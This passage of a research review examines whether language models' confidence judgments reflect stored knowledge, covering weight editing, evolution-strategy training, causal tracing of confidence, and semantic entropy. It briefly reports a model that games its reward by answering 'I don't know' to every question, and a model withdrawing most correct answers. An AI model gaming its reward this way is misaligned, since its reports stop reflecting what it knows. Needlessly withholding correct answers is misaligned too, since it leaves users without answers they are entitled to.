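Editing a model's weights directly can change an answer with less exposure to the question than fine-tuning, which shows the model the question many times. Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts with MEMIT, which extends Meng and colleagues' editing method to many facts at once. Accuracy on these facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

The fall in AUROC is almost meaningless, because the model had got only seven of the 200 facts right before the edit, and an AUROC based on seven right answers has a margin of error of more than 0.2 in each direction. The AUROC after the edit is more reliable, because it compares 128 right answers with 72 wrong ones. It is close to chance, so J hardly separated the edits that had worked from those that had failed. Fu and colleagues don't report the average J for the edited facts before and after the edit, which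 would be the most useful number.

The edit did less damage than fine-tuning to the model's performance on unrelated questions. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines the three standards researchers usually use to judge an edit: reliability (the model gives the new answer), generality (it does so when the question is reworded), and locality (its answers to unrelated questions stay the same). On 1,000 unrelated trivia questions, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.7% and AUROC from 0.726 to 0.709. Because the damage was so small, a larger editing experiment that records J for each fact would be a good test.

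### Does the judgment form after the fact is recalled?

Fu and colleagues also used causal tracing to find where the judgment forms. They restored each layer and measured how much of the original yes/no judgment came back. In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery peaked at layers 20 and 21 of 28, whereas Meng and colleagues had traced factual recall to about a third of the way through the network. Fu and colleagues suggest that the judgment is about the model's knowledge and is separate from recall.

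The contrast compares results from different models and different places in the text. The figure for factual recall comes from GPT-2 XL and refers to the last token of the subject's name. Causal tracing of facts also finds a second, later site at the token where the model is about to write its answer. The model has to form any reply there, whether it is "Seattle" or "yes". Fu and colleagues' own traces fit this explanation. Restoring the question's tokens had most of its effect in the early and middle layers, and only the tokens after the question had their main effect in the late layers. In the 14B model, the late signal appeared whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the judgment was yes or no, although each of these groups contained at most three examples.

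The researchers tested six versions of the judgment prompt, some with letters or numbers in place of yes and no, on 40 questions. The peak stayed at layer 20 or 21, but all six versions asked whether the model could answer. The researchers did not run a control with an unrelated yes/no question about the same text, such as whether it mentions a person. If that judgment also peaks at layer 20, the depth is a property of yes/no replies in general. If it peaks elsewhere, the judgment of answerability could still depend on either the recalled fact or how easily the model recalled it.

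### Training a model to report what it knows

Park and colleagues (February 2026) tried to strengthen the link between a model's knowledge and its judgments. They used an evolution strategy, a method that improves a model by trial and error:

1. They make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Each copy answers a batch of trivia questions. In a separate context, it replies yes or no when asked whether it knows each answer.
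3. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matches the outcome.
4. They shift the original weights towards the random changes that earned high scores, and repeat the process 750 times.

The reward includes a point for correct answers because, when Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question and then accurately report that it didn't know.

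The training raised type-2 d′ in all five of the small models in their main comparison:

| Model | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 also answered 85% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% to 61% for the trained small models, so similar scores don't show that the small models judge themselves equally well.

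Part of the gain came from better use of information the models already had. In the 1.5B model, the AUROC of the graded judgments rose from 0.67 before training to 0.75 after. An AUROC of 0.67 would correspond to a d′ of about 0.63 if the judgments followed two bell curves of equal width, but the model's yes/no replies before training had a d′ of only 0.20.

The improvement carried over to three other sets of factual questions. On FreebaseQA, for example, the 1.5B model's d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned only which TriviaQA topics are hard. But getting better at recognizing obscure names would also improve its judgments on the other sets.

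### Newly learned fictional facts

To exclude cue familiarity, Park and colleagues turned to facts that no model could have met before. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, provide documents about 100 invented events, with questions on each. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the question-answer pairs, ten times over, and then applied the evolution strategy using only TriviaQA:

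| | Correct | Judgment matched outcome | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 |
| After learning the fictional answers | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 |
| After the evolution strategy | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 |

They argue that the model must be using its internal states, because its training included no questions about whether it knew these facts. The experiment rules out a memorised reply to such questions, but the model could still be relying on familiarity, because it was trained on the factual questions together with their answers.

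The paper doesn't specify which questions the model was tested on, but accuracy of about 51% after training on half of the pairs suggests that the test covered both halves and that the model mostly got the taught half right. Its correct answers would then be to questions it had seen ten times and its wrong answers to questions it had never seen, so a judgment based only on whether a question looked familiar would separate them. The invented names alone might not reveal which half a question came from, since there are many questions about each event and a random split would put the same names in both halves. But the full wording of a question would still be familiar only in the taught half.

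A bigger problem is that the trained model's d′ of 0.65 in the table rests on very few yes replies. A model that replied no to every question would match the outcome whenever its answer was wrong, which is 48.91% of the time, and the trained model matched it 48.97% of the time. If the trained model had replied yes about half the time, a d′ of 0.65 would have produced a match of about 63%. The published figures are consistent only if it replied yes to fewer than one question in a thousand. The full dataset has about 7,500 questions, so even if Park and colleagues used all of them, the model gave only about five yes replies. One or two more mistaken ones could have undone most of the gain.

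Unless the table contains an error or many replies were neither yes nor no, the trained model denied knowing almost every fictional fact, although it could answer half of the questions. Before training with the evolution strategy, it had replied yes to at least 45% of them. So the experiment doesn't show that its judgments followed its new knowledge. If anything, training on TriviaQA seems to have taught the model to say no to questions about obscure people and events, which would mean it relied on cue familiarity.

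### Separating a cue from general damage

A loss of resolution after an update is evidence about cues only if the update didn't simply make the model worse. In a separate run, Fu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on trivia cut accuracy on maths word problems from 80% to 37%, and even the method that replaced only wrong answers cut it to 65%. Yet scores on two multiple-choice exams rose slightly after ordinary fine-tuning, so researchers can't rely on a single general test to detect the damage. In an extreme case, Park and colleagues replaced the evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, and accuracy on the fictional questions dropped to nearly zero, leaving almost no new knowledge for the model to judge.

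One control is a sham update, which gives the model the same amount of training on questions it already answers correctly. If J loses as much resolution after the sham as after the real update, the new facts did not cause the loss. Testing the model on unrelated yes/no questions would show whether it had become worse at yes/no replies in general.

A stronger design would use two copies of a model and two sets of invented facts, A and B. The first copy learns the answers to set A and sees the questions in set B equally often without answers. The second copy does the reverse. Researchers then ask both copies the same question and subtract one J from the other:

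difference = J (copy that learned the answer) − J (copy that saw only the question)

Averaging over both sets cancels out general damage, because both copies have had the same kind and amount of training. It also cancels out the effects of a question's wording and of how many times the model has seen the question. Schunn and colleagues used the same idea in people when they blanked the screen before anyone could answer an arithmetic problem.

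Repeatedly seeing a question without an answer might teach a model that it has none. A third copy that saw neither set, but had the same amount of other training, would show whether exposure alone lowers J. If the copies that learned the answers still gave higher judgments than both of the others, familiarity with the question couldn't fully explain the difference. The judgment could still depend on how easily the model retrieves the answer, so researchers would also have to compare facts that are equally easy to retrieve.

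## Is the confidence a model states a readout of its token probabilities?

If a model's judgments depend on how easily it retrieves an answer, its token probabilities seem like the obvious measure of that ease. To write "Seattle", a model first computes a probability for that word. If it then states 80% confidence, it might just be reporting that probability.

A model's stated confidence can't be a literal readout of its token probabilities, because the model gets back only the chosen token, without its probability. But when it generates later tokens, it can attend to the hidden states that produced that probability, so its stated confidence could be based on them.

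### What a token probability measures

Even a perfect readout of token probability wouldn't be a readout of the memory trace, because token probability also depends on wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. In an example from *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the right answer, "whirlpool bath", loses to "puddle" for this reason. Suppose that a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.20, "hot tub" 0.25, "Jacuzzi" 0.15 and "puddle" 0.30. The probability that the right answer loses to its synonyms is

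P(all wordings) − P(this wording) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

"Puddle" is the most probable single wording, although the model gives the right meaning twice as much probability.

Length causes another problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with every added token. Researchers therefore often use the length-normalised log-probability, which is the average over the n tokens of the answer:

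mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Take two answers to different questions, again with invented numbers:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Whole answer | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Buenos Aires | 0.50, 0.98 | 0.49 | −0.36 |

The product of the token probabilities is higher for "Lisbon", but their average is higher for "Buenos Aires". The average is a misleading measure of confidence here because "Aires" nearly always follows "Buenos", so its high probability is little evidence that the answer is right. The model made its only real choice at "Buenos", to which it gave a lower probability than to "Lisbon".

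### Which kind of confidence is more accurate?

Early comparisons disagreed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the calibration error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models' stated confidence tended to be much too high. Better prompts reduced the calibration error, but predicting which answers were wrong remained difficult. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence and token probabilities agreed best in GPT-4, where their average rank correlation was still only 0.42.

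Later work hasn't settled whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B and got the opposite result from Tian and colleagues. Averaged over nine sets of science questions, the model's calibration error was about 27 points for stated confidence and 17 for the probability of its first token. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the method of comparison can change which of the two measures looks better, even for the same answers.

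Results for resolution are mixed too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.62–0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51–0.68 for stated confidence in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. But in models that reason in writing first, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. These models' uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final answer captures little of it.

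Neither kind of confidence reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most confidence measures had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

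These scores don't show whether one kind of confidence is a copy of the other. Two unrelated signals can have the same AUROC, and a poor copy can have a lower AUROC than the original.

### Rounding, scales and roles

A model's stated confidence also reflects which numbers it tends to choose. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, where about a fifth of the whole numbers are multiples of five, at least 58% of every model's ratings were multiples of five. On that scale, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were clearly out of range.

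Dai and Wang also report that a scale from 0 to 20 gave better resolution than one from 0 to 100, and that a scale from 60 to 100 gave much worse resolution. The clustering is clear, but I am less sure of these comparisons, because the same rating could count as "high" on one scale and not on another. The researchers counted a rating as high if it was more than 90% of the way up the scale (95% in a second analysis). With the 90% cutoff, a 95 is high on a scale from 0 to 100 but not on one from 60 to 100. Comparing AUROC across the scales would avoid this problem.

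Rounding makes a weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability hard to interpret. A model that based its rating only on token probability and then rounded it to 90, 95 or 100 would still show an imperfect correlation.

Assigning a model a role can also shift its stated confidence. Xu and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to estimate how many of ten questions they would get right. The estimates were higher when the model played an expert and lower when it played a layman, although accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that the role affects the estimate directly, but the token probabilities may have changed too, even with equal accuracy.

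### When does a model work out its confidence?

Tracing how a model produces a confidence rating is a better way to find out what the rating is based on. Kumaran and colleagues did this in March 2026 with Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model with 62 layers. They considered two possibilities. The model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for a rating, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer while processing it and retrieve that assessment later, which they call caching.

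The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon. Since the model processes text from left to right, its hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have assessed the answer, at least in part, before reaching the request.

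The researchers first tried steering. They took 25 answers with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest, all correct, and used the difference between their average hidden states as a direction. Adding this direction at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same method worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break. In the main tests, the added direction was at most 15% as large as the hidden state, so these results are better evidence about normal processing than those from the experiments on known and unknown names, which used much stronger steering.

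They then tried patching, which works like causal tracing. Replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers reduced confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original state at the line break, in layer 25 only, brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token brought back none.

The line break might carry only the content of the answer, so the researchers also ran the swap experiment mentioned earlier. They used 400 high-rated and 400 low-rated answers, with questions and answers matched for length. Swapping in a state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, which control for the disruption that any swapped-in state causes.

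Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, 12 layers at a time, in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, no more than in a control |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21%, most at layers 30–36 |
| Line break to the answer | about 20%, most at layers 22–28 |

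Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon where the model writes its rating. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't work out its confidence only when asked.

The line break is unlikely to be the only route, since almost four-fifths of the ratings stayed the same when the connection between it and the colon was blocked. In the longer prompt, blocking that connection had no effect, probably because the information also travelled through the many tokens in between. The main results held in Qwen2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that reasons in writing, patching and swapping worked, but erasing the state at the line break had no effect. The end of the written reasoning carried the same information.

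### How much do token probabilities explain?

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether this cached assessment just summarises the answer's token probabilities. They calculated six measures for each answer: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of its token log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities of its first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in the model's ratings. Hidden activity at the line break explained a further 38%.

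Rounding can't explain this gap, because the hidden activity was used to predict the same ten coarse ratings. The ratings also aren't mostly noise, since ratings that an earlier prompt elicited for the same answers explained 40% of the variance. The minimum token probability alone explained as much as all six measures together, and more than the mean (8%), as we might expect if an answer like "Buenos Aires" is only as certain as its least certain token.

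The 38% shows that the assessment contains something the six measures miss, but that may not be knowledge. The computation that produces the rating passes through the line break, so the hidden state there should predict the rating whatever the rating is based on.

The stated confidence could still reflect another kind of token probability. All six measures concern the wording the model chose, and none adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, such as "whirlpool bath", "hot tub" and "Jacuzzi", as semantic entropy tries to do. A rating based on the total probability of a meaning could correlate only weakly with the probability of one wording. The regression also captures only straight-line relationships. Adding the total probability of each meaning as a seventh measure would be a useful check.

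There is a second argument against a simple readout. The model produces the first token of its answer from its hidden state at the colon before the answer. If the rating came from the same signal, changing that state should change the rating, but steering, patching and erasing it all had no effect. The null result from erasing is weak evidence, because a state can carry the information and still be dispensable, as in Magistral. The null result from steering is better evidence, because steering at the line break worked on the same kind of prompt.

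*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It reports that hidden activity just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in confidence based on log-probability, and predicted each mostly independently of the other. But its questions were multiple-choice, and the signal was almost absent before the model had read the options. A model that has read the options can assess them before it picks one, whereas the trivia questions gave it nothing to assess until it had an answer. Both results fit the idea that the model evaluates how well a particular answer suits the question.

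### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of model of decision confidence. In a first-order model, one signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it, so someone who judges that dots on a screen are moving left is more confident the more strongly the evidence favoured "left". In a second-order model, confidence also draws on a separate signal that evaluates the choice and can indicate that it was wrong. A typist who feels, without looking at the screen, that she has hit the wrong key seems to have such a signal.

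The first-order account is that a language model's stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that a model that worked this way could never detect its own errors. If it always writes the most probable token, the answer it chose is also the one it is most confident in.

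A model whose stated confidence is a plain readout of its token probabilities can still report that its answer is probably wrong. It may give its best answer a probability of only 0.3 and spread the rest over twenty others, and the 0.3 would then be a good reason to doubt the answer. But such a first-order model can't reject an answer to which it gave a high probability, or prefer another answer to the one it chose.

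The experiment itself provides a better test. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer again and asked whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Mean log-probability predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, which rose to 0.83 when the researchers added stated confidence as a predictor.

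The most informative result comes from the wrong answers, where mean log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. If the confidence rating and the verdict were both readouts of mean log-probability, log-probability should have predicted the verdicts on wrong answers too. The two judgments evidently share some other source.

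That source is not necessarily a better guide to the truth. Across all the questions, stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was right about as well as log-probability did (0.74 and 0.76). Two judgments would also agree with each other if both were based on the same misleading impression.

### Confidence in an answer, or willingness to stand by it

Kumaran's June 2026 study suggests that whatever stated confidence adds to token probabilities may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a later prompt, they decided whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

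Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions better than its accuracy simply because the model applies a cutoff. If it withholds every answer it rates below 70, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49, about chance).

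Cacioli concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. Readiness can differ from accuracy. In his tests, DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers on five sets of tasks, although it had a perfect score on four of them.

This result casts some doubt on the March paper's claim that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of answer quality. A richer evaluation should help predict which answers are right. But the four models were answering multiple-choice questions, where wrong options are usually written to look plausible. If a model rates an answer partly by its plausibility, the rating will predict correctness poorly on such questions, and better on open questions where wrong answers are less carefully chosen. Koriat's deceptive questions had a similar effect on people, whose feelings of knowing came from the same source as usual but no longer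 predicted success. Repeating the analysis on open trivia questions would show whether the remainder is uninformative in general or only when the wrong options are plausible.

### Plausibility or the stored fact?

There is good evidence that stated confidence is not simply a readout of token probabilities, at least in Gemma 3 27B and a few other open models. This doesn't mean that the model checks its answer against a stored fact. An answer can fit a question because it is the right kind of thing, because it often appears alongside the name in the question, or because it sounds like what people usually say. Each of these is a cue, and a second-order model can be built entirely from cues.

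The error-detection study included a test of plausibility. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions, and Gemma judged these as "the candidate's answer":

| Wrong answer | Accepted as correct | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 31% | 0.31 |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 0.12 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 0.06 |

Confidence was lower for less plausible answers, as expected if Gemma based its confidence on plausibility. But Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, so it could have rejected wrong answers by comparing them with its own. It may reject plausible wrong answers less often because they are closer to the right one.

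When Gemma revised a wrong answer, neither its stated confidence nor its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right, but a probe of the hidden state at the line break predicted this slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.61, from 856 revisions). The hidden state may therefore contain some information about stored knowledge, namely whether a better answer is available. But the result would be the same if a rival answer had already been partly retrieved, in which case the probe would be detecting accessibility rather than a direct reading of the memory trace.

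To separate the two, researchers could teach a model about invented people and then ask it to rate several answers to the same question. Suppose that the training text states that Ivo Lantree was born in Turin and, equally often, that he taught in Genoa, and never connects him with Bologna. The model then rates each city as an answer to "Where was Ivo Lantree born?":

| Answer | Linked to his name | Stored as his birthplace |
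|---|---|---|
| Turin | Yes | Yes |
| Genoa | Yes | No |
| Bologna | No | No |

All three cities are plausible birthplaces. If the model's rating depends on association with the name, Turin and Genoa should get equally high ratings and Bologna a lower one. If it depends on the stored fact, Turin should get a higher rating than Genoa. The cities should rotate across several copies of the model, like the names in the earlier proposal. Wording the question differently from the training text would keep the model from answering by recognizing a familiar phrase.

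For many people, the model would probably rate Turin higher because it can recall "Turin" as the birthplace and match it to the answer. The more informative cases are those where the model fails to produce the birthplace in repeated attempts and gives Turin and Genoa the same token probability as answers. If Turin still got higher ratings in those cases, neither token probability nor simple association could explain the difference. Researchers could then swap the two answers' hidden states at the line break to test whether the cached assessment already contains this difference.

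## Does agreement among sampled answers measure what accessibility measures in people?

Suppose someone has to decide whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. She remembers that Sydney is the largest city, has a famous opera house and hosted the Olympics. She also vaguely remembers a parliament in Canberra. Three considerations favour Sydney and one favours Canberra, so she chooses Sydney and feels fairly sure.

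In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) proposed that confidence in a choice between two answers usually comes from a small sample of considerations that people draw from memory, such as facts, associations and hunches. In this model, each consideration counts as one vote. People choose the answer with more votes, and the more the votes agree, the more confident they are. In Koriat's older accessibility model, the feeling of knowing depends instead on how much comes to mind.

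Researchers use a similar-looking method with language models, asking a model the same question many times and treating agreement among its answers as a sign that it knows the answer.

### Confidence when most people are wrong

Koriat assumes that people draw their considerations from a similar pool. Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour one answer, and each person draws seven at random. Then 87% of people will choose that answer, with an average of 5.2 of their seven considerations favouring it. The other 13% draw an unusual sample that usually favours their answer only narrowly, with an average of 4.3 considerations out of seven. People who give the common answer should therefore be more confident than people who give the rare one, whether or not the common answer is correct.

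Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, had already collected suitable data. He gave 41 students 105 questions with two possible answers each, including many misleading ones, and asked for their confidence from 50% to 100%:

| | Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
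| Most people wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

On the 13 questions that most people got wrong, students were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports the same reversal in 16 experiments across several domains, and *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning* reports it for logic problems.

In another of Koriat's tasks, 100 people matched pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know with their English translations, such as deciding which of "tuun" and "luk" means "deep" and which means "shallow". Their confidence still followed the common answer, right or wrong, even though they had no stored translations to detect. A defender of direct access could say that the students had stored the wrong answers and detected those, as with the feeling of knowing, but that doesn't explain this result.

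The human experiment most like repeated sampling from a model had only three participants. Each matched the same 84 word pairs 20 times, on successive days where possible. All three were 2 to 6 percentage points more confident when they gave their own more frequent answer than when they gave the other one.

None of these experiments measured the considerations directly. Koriat inferred agreement among them from how many people chose an answer, or how often one person repeated it. People also reach common answers faster, so they could be using speed as their cue for confidence. Koriat treats speed as a by-product of agreement, which is plausible but hard to test with these data. The evidence that people are more confident in common answers is much stronger than the evidence that this confidence comes from sampling considerations and counting them.

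### Measuring agreement in a model

Simply counting identical strings would understate a model's agreement with itself, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar solved this problem in 2023 with semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed further in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
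2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a separate language model checks.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, pₖ is the share of answers in group k:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats, the entropy is

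−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80

Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

Some versions weight each sample by the probability the model gave it, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) does in its comparison of methods for detecting false answers. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) also samples several responses but compares them directly, for instance by how many words they share.

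Semantic entropy predicts correctness fairly well. Yona and colleagues report that its AUROC in the 2024 paper averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. It also seems to detect something different from familiarity. In Brzezinka's study of Polish athletes, semantic entropy over five answers separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below that of the measure of how concentrated the model's activity was. But it was better at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. That figure is the best of several comparisons on only 42 names, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

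*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes two weaknesses that newer methods address. A small sample can miss some of the answers a model might give, so some methods estimate how many meanings are missing. Sorting answers into separate groups ignores partial similarity, so other methods measure how close the meanings are. Neither change solves the problem of wrong answers that a model gives every time. SelfCheckGPT has the same problem, according to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026).

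### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They took the model's most probable answer to a trivia or science question and sampled 15 more. If all 16 had the same wrong meaning, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested how well several methods separated errors from right answers:

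| | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Model's probability that its answer is "true" | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Most of the semantic entropy result follows from the definition of a repeated error, although it resembles Koriat's reversal. These errors all have zero entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, 90% of the pairs are ties and the rest are in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 0.45. (Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the researchers drew new samples for the test.) Koriat's result did not follow from his definition, because he sorted the questions by which answer people chose and measured confidence separately.

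The probe still worked fairly well, so the hidden states contain some information about errors that sampling can't reveal. But this information isn't necessarily private to the model, because a probe on another model that reads the question and answer can detect these errors about as well. When Tan and colleagues gave other models science questions with Qwen2.5-7B's answers, probes on two models with only 3 billion weights scored 0.81, almost the same as a probe on Qwen2.5-7B (0.83). A probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87.

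Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many repeated ones. If this trend continues in larger models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of errors.

Language models may have no close counterpart to the shared pool of considerations in Koriat's model. People's considerations overlap enough for one person's confidence to predict what others will choose. But when Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time. Part of the reason for this low overlap must be that the larger model answers more questions correctly, so a comparison between equally accurate models would be more informative.

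### Does the model's own judgment follow agreement?

So far, researchers have done the counting. To find out whether a model's judgment follows agreement too, Fu and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common wrong answer, and compared it with J, the model's relative probability of "yes" when asked whether it can answer:

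| Agreement on a wrong answer | Questions | Average J |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 840 | 0.41 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.49 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.57 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.59 |
| 80–100% | 31 | 0.81 |

The model got every sampled answer wrong, so differences in accuracy can't explain the rise. This is the closest result in a language model to Koriat's finding that confidence follows the favoured answer when that answer is wrong.

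The link is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and the most striking figure comes from just 31 questions. Some of those 31 answers may have been right, because a reference answer can be out of date or too narrow, and bad marking is a likely explanation when a model gives the same "wrong" answer 16 times. Checking the answers by hand would show whether they were marked correctly.

The type of question could also produce the correlation. A question about which US state a town is in has at most 50 sensible answers, while a question about who wrote a little-known song has thousands. Wrong guesses will agree more often on the first question. If the model usually does better on questions with few possible answers, J could be higher for them without depending on agreement. Comparing questions of the same type would help rule this out.

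Fu and colleagues tested only the model they had trained to make these judgments, as in their context experiment. That training rewards the use of any signal that correlates with correctness, including agreement among sampled answers, so the result may not hold for an ordinary model.

### Counting samples and making a judgment

In Koriat's model, a person samples several considerations within a single decision, and the agreement among them produces her confidence in her answer. Semantic entropy is more like the experiment in which three people repeated the task 20 times. It measures how much a language model's answers vary between runs, but the model has no access to the other answers when it writes each one.

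The model does have the probabilities from which the samples are drawn. When one-word answers are sampled without adjusting those probabilities, each answer's expected share of the samples equals its probability. Agreement then estimates the total probability of a meaning, added over its different wordings. Kumaran and colleagues did not include this total among the six measures they used to predict stated confidence. A judgment that rises and falls with agreement could therefore depend on a single probability distribution, without anything like a vote among considerations.

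Researchers can also change agreement without changing the model. Suppose that a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which correspond to an entropy of 0.80. Many experiments sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

0.49 / 0.54 = 0.91, 0.04 / 0.54 = 0.07, 0.01 / 0.54 = 0.02

The entropy falls to 0.35, although the weights and the question are the same, so the drop doesn't reflect any increase in the model's confidence. Experimenters have no equivalent setting that changes how consistently a person answers.

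Training can also change agreement without a matching change in knowledge. Fu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach 5,000 answers to Qwen2.5-7B. Semantic entropy then predicted correctness barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 on taught questions and 0.53 on untaught ones. The researchers sampled the answers from the updated model, so the measure couldn't have been out of date. They suggest that training altered the model's output probabilities in ways that no longer matched its knowledge.

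A model might be able to use information about agreement without drawing any samples. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained simple probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. As Brzezinka explains, the probes replace repeated sampling with a reading of the model's activity, which takes less computation. This matters for the comparison with people because some information about how much the answers would vary is available in a single run.

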